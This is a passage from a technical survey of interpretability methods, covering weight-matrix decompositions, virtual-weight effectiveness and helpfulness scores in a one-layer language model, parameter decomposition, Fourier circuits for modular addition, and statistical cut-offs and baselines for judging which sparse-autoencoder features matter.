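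Contributions to a neuron's input add up, but their effects on its output may not, as in the earlier AND example. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for such interactions and concludes that scoring each connection independently can't always capture how much it matters.

### Splitting weight matrices into read and write directions

A single weight matrix usually handles many features, so it helps to split it into parts that each read one direction and write one direction. The weights alone don't determine which split to use. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix can be split into one part for each axis, but any other pair of perpendicular directions works equally well.

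Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use the network's activations to choose between the possible decompositions. Each part has a read direction u, a write direction w and a gate g, which is 1 when the part is active on a token and 0 otherwise. An active part takes the inner product of its input with u and writes that amount along w:

output = Σ g(u·x)w

The gates come from the latents of an SAE trained at the same time, so each part is active exactly when one latent is. A researcher can guess the part's meaning from the texts where it is active. Training minimizes the errors in both the matrix's output and the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the researchers divided each of the 72 attention and MLP matrices into 6,144 parts, of which an average of 32 were active on each token.

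To find connections, they score each pair of parts by

average of [g₂ × g₁(u₁·x)] × (w₁·u₂)

The average measures how much part 1 writes while part 2 is active, and the inner product measures how well part 1's write direction matches part 2's read direction. Suppose part 1 writes 5 units whenever it is active. If the two parts are active together on 10% of tokens and their directions have an inner product of 0.2, the score is 0.1. A perfectly aligned pair that is active together on 0.1% of tokens scores 0.005.

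The score still has some of the problems of raw weights. Doubling a reader's u and halving its w leaves its part of the matrix unchanged but doubles all its incoming scores, so the scores are better for ranking the writers to one reader than for comparing readers. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in the average. Between layers, Cao and colleagues leave out normalization for simplicity.

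Cao and colleagues tested the decomposition on one prompt from the name-completion task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In an induction head, one query part was active on names and one key part on tokens that follow names. Deleting both from the weights removed the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the word after the first "John". In a later head that suppresses the repeated name, deleting another pair greatly reduced attention to the second "John".

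The interaction scores also linked parts for repeated names in two earlier heads to the inputs of that later head, which matches the known circuit. The evidence for these links is weaker because the deletions tested only attention within single heads. The decomposition had no part specific to "Mary", and some parts with similar descriptions remained unexplained.

In a broader test on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one part and one that activated a different part. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 37% for parts from an earlier decomposition method and 20% for guessing. Editing was less precise. When the researchers deleted the parts with the largest estimated effect on one latent of a separate SAE, only 4% of the total change across that SAE's latents was in the target latent, about three times the share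 from deleting random parts.

### Describing SAE latents from their weights

An SAE latent's weights give evidence of its meaning beyond the texts that activate it. Its encoder vector reads from the residual stream, so multiplying that vector by the token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate the latent. Its decoder vector writes to the stream, so multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which output tokens the latent makes more likely.

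Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated this in a method called WeightLens, which they applied to transcoder latents. For GPT-2, it selects tokens whose score is more than 4 standard deviations above the average. It also finds latents in earlier layers with unusually large virtual weights to the latent under study, and adds their tokens to the list. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate input token and keeps those that activate the latent.

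The last step matters because an extreme score can arise by chance. If the scores were normally distributed, between one and two of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would pass the threshold for each latent. The check runs on single tokens, so it needs no dataset, but it can't confirm the predicted output tokens. The resulting descriptions matched or beat those from activation-based methods for latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, but latents that depend on context need other methods.

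Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how many latents have a clear token-level meaning. They counted a latent if the ten output tokens it promotes most have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria, so about a quarter appear to predict specific output tokens directly.

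This figure depends heavily on the thresholds. The researchers set each one at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model. In that layer, three unrelated criteria would pass 12.5% of latents and three identical ones would pass 50%. Changing the percentile moves the result over a wide range:

| Percentile used for each threshold | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
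| 25th | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama, almost no latents in the early layers predict output tokens, but over half of those in the final layer do. Latents that recognize specific input tokens show the opposite trend. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, both kinds are most common in the early and late layers. A latent's read and write directions can differ considerably. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B and much lower in Llama.

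Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablation in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. For each latent that passed, they chose the text that activated it most and set its coefficient to zero. The logit of its top predicted token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a latent that failed all three criteria changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

The comparison favours the latents that passed. The token was their top prediction, and the researchers matched the two latents' decoder lengths but not their coefficients. Ablating a latent removes its decoder vector multiplied by its coefficient. The passing latent was at its most active, so ablating it probably removed a much larger vector. The result is good evidence that the weights identify a token the latent affects, but poor evidence that passing latents matter more than others.

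A latent that predicts no particular token can still influence attention. Liu and Deng multiplied the latents' decoder vectors by the next layer's query and key matrices, and simulated how much each latent would attend to every other. For 54% of Gemma 2 9B's latents and 10% of Llama's, at least one head put over 95% of its attention on ten others. Ablating such latents changed the head's attention more than ablating other latents did in at least 93% of pairs, but the coefficients were again unmatched. The simulation also spreads attention across all the latents at once, although only a small fraction are active on any real token.

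These calculations normalize each decoder vector separately, but the model normalizes the whole residual stream. Leaving out the normalization changed the ranking of latents only slightly, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Neither version accounts for the actual size of the stream, so the similarity of their rankings doesn't show how well either matches the model's behaviour on text.

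### A component graph checked against ablation

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) combine weights with activations to score the connections between whole heads and MLP layers. For a connection to an MLP layer, they multiply the earlier component's actual output by the layer's input weights and take the length of the result. For a connection to a head, they calculate how much the earlier component's output adds to each position's attention score, then take the standard deviation across positions. The standard deviation ignores any amount added equally to every score, which would not change the attention weights.

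To test the scores, the researchers added up each component's connections to all later heads, and separately to all later MLP layers, over 1,000 sentences. They subtracted the component's output from what those heads or MLP layers received and measured the rise in perplexity on other text. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and rise in perplexity ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 among components in the same layer.

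The scores are therefore useful for choosing which components to ablate first. But the test covers a component's total influence on later heads or MLP layers, not individual connections. Some of the correlation may also reflect the size of each component's output, since a larger output raises the score and does more damage when removed.

Chen and colleagues tested individual connections in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task by tracing contributions backwards from particular heads. The known circuit includes connections through queries, keys and values. In each case, the expected type of earlier head appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of third or better.

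However, first-layer components also received high scores on every prompt, even those without the task. When the prompts were changed so that all three names were different, known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but first-layer components appeared almost as often as before. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a bias term, much like neuron B in the earlier example, whose contribution is large but nearly constant.

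## Large weights against measured effects in a one-layer language model

Reading the weights would be a quick way to find strong features if the largest weights also had the largest effects on the output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic tested whether they do, using a transformer small enough that they could estimate the effect of every virtual weight.

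### Interference weights in a toy model

The idea comes from *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), which revisits the reconstruction network of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network's output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so WᵀW contains the virtual weights from each input feature to each output feature. In the pentagon described earlier, each feature has one weight to itself and four to the other features. Reconstruction requires only the weight to itself. The other four, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, exist because five directions have to fit into two dimensions.

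Interference can be defined in two ways. It can be the difference between a network's actual weight and the ideal weight it would have with enough room. Or a weight can count as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. Turner and colleagues use the second definition, which doesn't require knowing the ideal weights.

In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, a weight's size was a good guide to whether it was useful. The useful weights were clearly positive in two networks trained from different seeds, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues then built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of connections to learn. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. But they had to choose the settings carefully,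 and the behaviour they wanted did not last when they trained the network to convergence. The toy models therefore don't show how much overlap a real language model has.

### One layer as 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons. It has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens of English text or code. They left out normalization, so every path between two components is a fixed product of matrices.

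Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder's 4,096 latents, which they call features. They multiplied out all the paths between inputs, features and output logits. There are 5,120 inputs, each a token or a position.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 |
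| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Input to logit, through the four heads | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, through the four heads | 83.9 |
| Input to input, setting the heads' attention scores | 104.9 |

These roughly 331 million weights give the same output as the original model when the transcoder's error is added back. Training could not set them independently, because they all come from 2.9 million parameters. For example, the 21 million direct weights from inputs to logits all pass through the same 256 dimensions, so a change that improves one also changes many others.

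### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The first of the study's two scores, effectiveness, measures how much a weight changes the output probabilities. If the weight adds aₖ to the logit of each token k, then

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here Varₚ(a) is the variance of these contributions when each token counts in proportion to its output probability, and E is the average over text. The score approximates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. A weight that raises all logits equally scores zero because it doesn't change the output probabilities.

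Suppose only two tokens can come next, and the weight adds a to the logit of the one with probability p. The average contribution is pa, so the variance is

p(a − pa)² + (1 − p)(0 − pa)² = p(1 − p)a²

and the effectiveness is half of that.

| Probability of the token | Amount added to its logit | Effectiveness (nats) | Exact KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 |

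The second weight pushes three times as hard, but its effectiveness is 28 times lower. Removing it would lower the token's probability from 0.1% to 0.005%, which hardly changes the prediction. The table also shows that the approximation becomes less accurate for large pushes.

In the full model, a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit has an effectiveness of

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

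The score therefore depends on the size of the weight, how often and how strongly its source is active, and how plausible its target is at those moments. For a weight into a feature, Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's activation without the weight. This measures the effect of a weight that keeps a feature switched off, which a gradient would not show.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight that adds a to one token's logit, the loss changes by

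ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−a)))

plus a further a if that token is the correct one. With p = 50% and a = 1, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.38 when it is not. The weight is helpful overall if the token is correct more than 38% of the time. Because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, the researchers used a billion tokens to estimate the average for the weights they sampled.

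### The largest weight from "IN"

The training data includes titles in capital letters, containing words such as ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the top weights from "IN", because the other paths keep "utions" improbable. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capitals.

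Removing such a weight would reduce the loss very little. In the two-token example, a push of 3 on a token that has a probability of 0.1% and is never correct adds only 0.001 nats to the loss each time. Training would still remove the push if it could change that weight alone, because even a small reduction in loss is an improvement. Turner and colleagues therefore take the weight as evidence of superposition. That seems right for a weight that is the largest of its kind, but some of the smaller harmful weights may just reflect unfinished training, because the loss was still falling when training stopped.

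### When the largest weights are useful

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its effect. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These large weights are helpful, and ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

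Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights favour Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, though it leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones near the top.

A feature's input weights can also be misleading. A third feature fires on newlines in blocks of consecutive code declarations. Its largest positive input weights come from token position, but position affects it less than these weights suggest because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average, and their sum never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to fire.

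The direct weight from the newline token to the feature is small. Attention to earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public", excites the feature, but by similar amounts on newlines and spaces. Spaces also have strongly negative direct weights, which keep the feature off, so it fires mainly on newlines. The effectiveness ranking puts these negative weights near the top. A researcher who looked only for the largest positive weights would miss how the feature distinguishes newlines from spaces.

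### How many weights matter

To see whether these cases are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the range of effectiveness. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every weight size. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle included both helpful and harmful ones. The most effective were all helpful, and the most effective weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Very high effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a connection is useful, but moderate effectiveness is little evidence either way.

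They also removed weights from the whole model, starting with those that had the least effect, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token equal probability.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights instead did more damage at every level of pruning. Keeping 15% of the 331 million weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, which is close to the original number, hurt performance badly.

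A better score probably wouldn't reduce the number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% had a positive average helpfulness. But the top 2.4% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the top 13.6% accounted for 99%. The harmful effects added up to about a thirteenth of the helpful ones. These totals come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect, as with the backup heads described earlier.

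Turner and colleagues think the main obstacle is the choice of units. A rule such as "a token that ends a word is followed by one that begins a word" takes a huge number of weights written token by token, but could take a single weight between two groups of tokens. They also note that some of their transcoder features respond to unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too. This mixing doesn't affect the "utions" result, which involves only an input token and an output token.

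Both scores take too much computation in large models. A faster alternative multiplies each virtual weight by statistics of how the two features are active together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested a version of this on larger models. Another language model was asked to predict which of three to five similar-looking features would change an answer when suppressed. Its score improved from 0.457 to 0.381 (0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when it was also given the features that each candidate most affects. The test had only ten groups of features, so this is weak evidence.

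### Parts of the weights that can be removed

Turner and colleagues chose the units first and then measured the connections between them. Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, instead learns the units from what can be removed without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into the same kind of parts as Cao and colleagues:

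W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Part c reads along V_c and writes along U_c, and Δ is whatever is left over. A second network, trained at the same time, gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every token. During training, each part is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole. A part with an importance of 0 can stay, shrink or disappear, and the output should remain the same whichever happens.

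The training loss has five terms. Two measure the change in output, one with random values of r and one with values that an optimizer chooses to make that change as large as possible. The other three penalize high importance, parts that are important on many tokens, and a large Δ. The second of these penalties favors splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method's predecessor, used only random values. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the optimizer's values in training, an optimizer could choose removals that made the output worse than random.

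The method tests combinations because two parts can cancel each other out. If one adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts the logit by 2, so both count as important.

### Results in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 parts available, and an average of 205 were important on each token. Giving it between half and four times as many parts hardly changed the number it used. Transcoders, by contrast, split their latents into narrower ones when they are made larger.

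| Parts kept (without Δ) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts | 2.72 |
| All parts, with random values of r | 2.84 |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The increase to 2.94 is substantial, since the original model had reached that loss after 12% of its training. The harder test is to search for the most damaging removals among the supposedly unimportant parts. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40 nats. For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives 67 nats.

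Interference may explain some of this. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add or subtract 0.01 from a logit at random. Together they typically move it by about 1. If an optimizer removes all the parts that subtract, the rest move it by about 50, even though no single part matters. To limit this effect, the tests required the optimizer to remove the same parts on all 128 texts in a batch. It still succeeded, so the decomposition probably has real defects. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make it much more robust.

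The same problem affects small circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the parts of the model responsible for this prediction, once with damaging removals and once without.

| | 6 parts, found without damaging removals | 150 parts, found with them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "her" with only these parts | 0.895 | 1.000 |
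| With random amounts of the others | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| With the most damaging amounts of the others | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two readable pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost". They are enough to produce "her", but they do not include the parts that normally suppress other answers. The damaging removals were chosen for a single prompt, so interference could also account for part of the drop. The 150 parts may therefore include some that the model does not ordinarily need.

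### What a strong feature would be

On this account, a feature is strong on a given token if removing the parts that read or write it would change the output. A large activation isn't enough. For example, one part of a query matrix responds strongly to most forms of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", because after "she" or "they" the query usually has no key to match.

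A researcher who knows a feature's direction d could calculate V_c·d and U_c·d for the important parts, and count how often such parts are important across a dataset. This would extend the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, who don't define a score for features.

Importance would also be a weak basis for ranking parts, because it is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and so hardly distinguishes a part the model needs a little from one it needs a lot. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and Bushnaq and colleagues identified 158 parts involved in that prediction. Ablating one MLP part lowered the probability to 0.158, ablating another lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The importance values alone would not have shown these differences.

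The other weakness is in how the method handles redundant parts. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, the method has to mark one as important, because removing both would damage the output. Once that one is guaranteed to stay, the other can be removed freely, and the penalty on importance pushes its value to 0, so two equally capable copies would get opposite scores. Helpfulness, like any measure that ablates one part at a time, would score both near zero.

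## Where to draw the line between strong and weak

The measures described so far give each feature a number, so dividing features into strong and weak requires a cut-off. If the numbers fall into two groups with a wide gap between them, as vector lengths do in some toy models, any cut-off inside the gap sorts the features the same way. The effectiveness of weights in Turner and colleagues' language model has no such gap, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off and justify it.

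### Five waves that carry a computation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They then worked out from its weights how it adds them (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

The model treats numbers as positions on circles. For a frequency k, the embedding stores the cosine and sine of the angle wa for each number a, where w = 2πk/113. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to get the angle of the sum:

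cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The sine works in a similar way. The output weights then give each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14, compared with 1 for the right answer, but −0.990 with k = 35. The model adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, this wrong answer would total 1.4 and the right one 5.

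Two kinds of measurement, size and ablation, pick out the same five of the 56 possible frequencies. In the matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits, everything outside these five makes up less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. For the ablations, the researchers removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. Removing all the others together lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

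Four more training runs gave the same kind of split. Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.7 nats.

| Run | Key frequencies | Loss (10⁻⁷ nats) | Loss without the key frequencies (nats) | Loss with only the key frequencies (10⁻⁷ nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 | 11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 0.60 |

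The key frequencies differ between runs, so the task doesn't determine which frequencies become strong. Key frequencies also differ in strength within a run. In run 2, the largest component that the output weights read from the neurons is more than three times the smallest.

### How far the clean split extends

Even in the original model, the criteria give different results for one frequency. The embedding contains six frequencies of appreciable size, so a researcher who looked only there would count six strong features, but later parts of the model use only five of them to any extent. The ablations don't fully establish what the sixth does, because they remove frequencies from the logits and so wouldn't detect an indirect role earlier in the network.

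The gap also depends on training. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit had formed by about epoch 9,400, but the weights became much sparser in frequency only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. The same measurement on an earlier checkpoint would show a less distinct split. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares small networks trained with different learning rules on addition modulo 31. One network relied on its leading frequencies, as the reference network did, but spread that reliance over more of them.

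Other properties don't separate the key frequencies so well. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reanalyzed the model trained on addition modulo 113. They varied its inputs continuously and measured how much each frequency's part of the computation distorts small circles. Ideal multiplication would give 0, and a comparable random map has a median of 1. The five key frequencies had medians between 0.30 and 0.44, while 20 random planes typically had a value of 0.70, but three of those planes fell within the key frequencies' range. Two of the key frequencies were also close to their final distortion values before training began. Low distortion therefore doesn't show that the model uses a frequency.

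The wrong choice of coordinates can also hide a gap between strong and weak features. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer trained on modular multiplication. Replacing each number with its discrete logarithm, the exponent that produces it from a fixed base, turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1.

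When the researchers looked for waves with the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's spectrum was almost flat, with a Gini coefficient of 0.071 (0 means all frequencies are equally strong, and values near 1 mean that a few dominate). When the numbers were ordered by their logarithms, four peaks appeared and the coefficient rose to 0.579. The share of neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency rose from zero to 97%. A smooth distribution of strengths may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong units.

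### Percentile cut-offs

When there is no visible gap, researchers often call a fixed percentage of features strong. This is useful for choosing what to examine first, but it sets the number of strong features in advance.

Sarkar and Deka set the threshold for their attribution scores so that the top 2% of 16,384 SAE latents counted as causal. This gives 328 latents whatever the scores are, so, as they acknowledge, they found the same number in Gemma 2 2B, in Gemma 2 9B, and in each of eight layers. A better comparison was to apply the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model's scores, which gave 336 latents but could have given a very different number. Across layers, the threshold is more informative than the count, because the score needed to reach the top 2% fell twentyfold from layer 1 to layer 23.

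The same problem affects percentages. In Pythia-410M, 4.8% of the latents that fired were causal, compared with 2.1% in Gemma 2 2B. Pythia's percentage is higher because 58% of its SAE's latents hardly ever fired, which made the denominator smaller. The causal count was again 2% of the whole dictionary.

A percentile cut-off can also fail when many scores are tied. In Pythia-70M, the score at the 92nd percentile was zero, so a cut-off meant to select the top 8% selected all 32,768 latents.

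### Absolute thresholds

If the threshold is fixed, the number of features classed as strong can vary. Sarkar and Deka applied the threshold from the smallest SAE to wider SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Latents that fire on more than 0.01% of tokens | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
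| Latents above the causal threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

They conclude that wider dictionaries mostly add latents with little effect on the output. The 95% interval for the causal growth, 3.9 to 4.9 times, is far below 15.6. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from resampling latents, and other choices matter much more.

The growth in the causal count depends on the threshold. With the threshold at a tenth of its original value, the count grew by a factor of 21, faster than the number of firing latents. It grew by a factor of 12 at three tenths of the original value, and by factors of 3.1 and 4.4 at three and ten times that value. The result failed the robustness test the researchers had set in advance. An appendix reports growth by factors of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of 12 at three tenths.

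The choice of SAEs also matters. The table uses SAEs with about the same number of active latents per token. In the standard set, where wider SAEs also had more active latents, the causal count rose 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801.

A fixed threshold can also miss features that a wider SAE has split. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a latent with a score of 3 becomes two latents with scores of 1.5. The count falls from one to zero, although the total effect is the same. Splitting may explain why the causal count fell to 171 at 65,536 latents before rising. From that low point to the largest SAE, the count grew 8.3 times while the dictionary grew 16 times, so their growth differs much less over this range.

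Sarkar and Deka fitted a two-parameter curve that levels off to the four widest SAEs to estimate how many causal latents an unlimited dictionary would contain. The estimate was 1,990, but the 95% interval was 0 to 4,225 by one method and 545 to 5,130 by another, so these data can't show where the count would level off.

A cut-off has a firmer basis when researchers already know which features should pass it. Earlier researchers had identified 56 latents in Pythia-70M that help match verbs to singular and plural subjects. On sentences suited to testing this, the top 1% of scores included 24 of them, the top 2% included 43 and the top 5% included 55. A researcher who wants to miss as little of this mechanism as possible could justify the top 5%, but would have to check 1,639 latents. On general text, almost none of the 56 passed, so a cut-off chosen this way applies only to inputs similar to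 those used to choose it.

### Baselines

Without a known answer, a researcher can compare a feature's score with scores from cases where the claimed structure is absent.

| Baseline | Explanation that a score above it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Random directions in the same layer | Any direction would have given a similar result |
| The same network with random weights | The architecture and the input are enough to produce the score |
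| Shuffled labels | The labels match the activations by chance |
| Repeated training runs | The result is peculiar to one run |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from an experiment in 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for their number. The paper gives a general formula for using any of these baselines. If n of B baseline scores are at least as high as the real one, then

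p = (n + 1) / (B + 1)

This p-value estimates how often the baseline alone would give a score at least this high. With B baselines, its smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 baselines and 0.0099 for 100.

When probes predicted whether film reviews were positive, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's score differed significantly from the scores of 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers scored significantly differently from the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, but their scores are poor evidence that they learned it.

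Random directions are the usual baseline for ablations. *Refit the Probe* compares its main ablations with 500 random ones at the same layer, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

Repeated runs can show which parts of a finding are stable. In modular addition, the gap between strong and weak frequencies recurs across runs, but which frequencies are strong changes. Many SAE latents don't recur across seeds, so a latent that scores high in one dictionary may not correspond to a stable feature.

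SAEs kept close to their random starting values can also serve as a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares normal SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with SAEs whose latent directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single latent had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An interpretability score of 0.87 is therefore not enough to count latents as real features of the model.

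However, this restriction still lets directions move substantially. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was at right angles to it. When the researchers froze the directions completely, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 for editing instead of 0.73. Learning the directions does make a difference, but these scores are a poor measure of it when the directions can move even partway.

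### Testing thousands of latents

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 10,000 SAE latents respond to French. For each latent, the researcher takes the difference between its average coefficients on French and other texts, and divides it by its standard error to get a score z. If a latent is unrelated to French, z follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Shuffling the labels many times would produce this null distribution directly.

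A single latent passes the usual 5% test if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 10,000 irrelevant latents, about 500 would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a latent passes only if its p-value is below 0.000005, which corresponds to a z above 4.56 or below −4.56. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the latents selected.

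Now suppose that 100 of the latents do respond to French, with z scores spread around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cut-off for z, in either direction | Expected false positives | Relevant latents found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (no correction) | 495 | 98 |
| 3.34 (10% false discovery rate) | 8 | 75 |
| 4.56 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 29 |

Without a correction, five out of six selected latents are false positives. The strictest cut-off removes nearly all of these but also misses 71 relevant latents. It is suitable for a claim about one particular latent, and the middle cut-off is suitable for a list of candidates for ablation.

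SAE latents often overlap, which makes Bonferroni's correction stricter than necessary. A shuffle test can account for the overlap if the researcher recalculates all 10,000 scores after each shuffle and records only the largest. A real score that exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant at the 5% level, with the number of latents already taken into account. This method also needs fewer shuffles than a Bonferroni test with a separate p-value for each latent, which would need at least 199,999 because the smallest p-value possible with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1).

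*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses a label-shuffling test, with the raw difference in average coefficient as the score. The largest difference averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, compared with 31.55 for the real labels. None of the shuffles came close to the real value, so p is 1/201. Raw differences favour latents with large coefficients, and a z score would make latents with small but reliable differences easier to detect.

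Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with artificial copies. The study took the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M SAE and made a copy of each, with the same correlations to the other latents but no additional information about whether a film review is positive. A classifier then received both sets. Each latent's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of latents below −t estimates the number of false positives above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

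(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The resulting threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. The formula holds only if at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. If two latents carry the same information, the classifier may give nearly all the weight to one of them. The copies also rely on the latents roughly following a normal distribution, which is doubtful for coefficients that are zero on most tokens.

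### What a significant result leaves open

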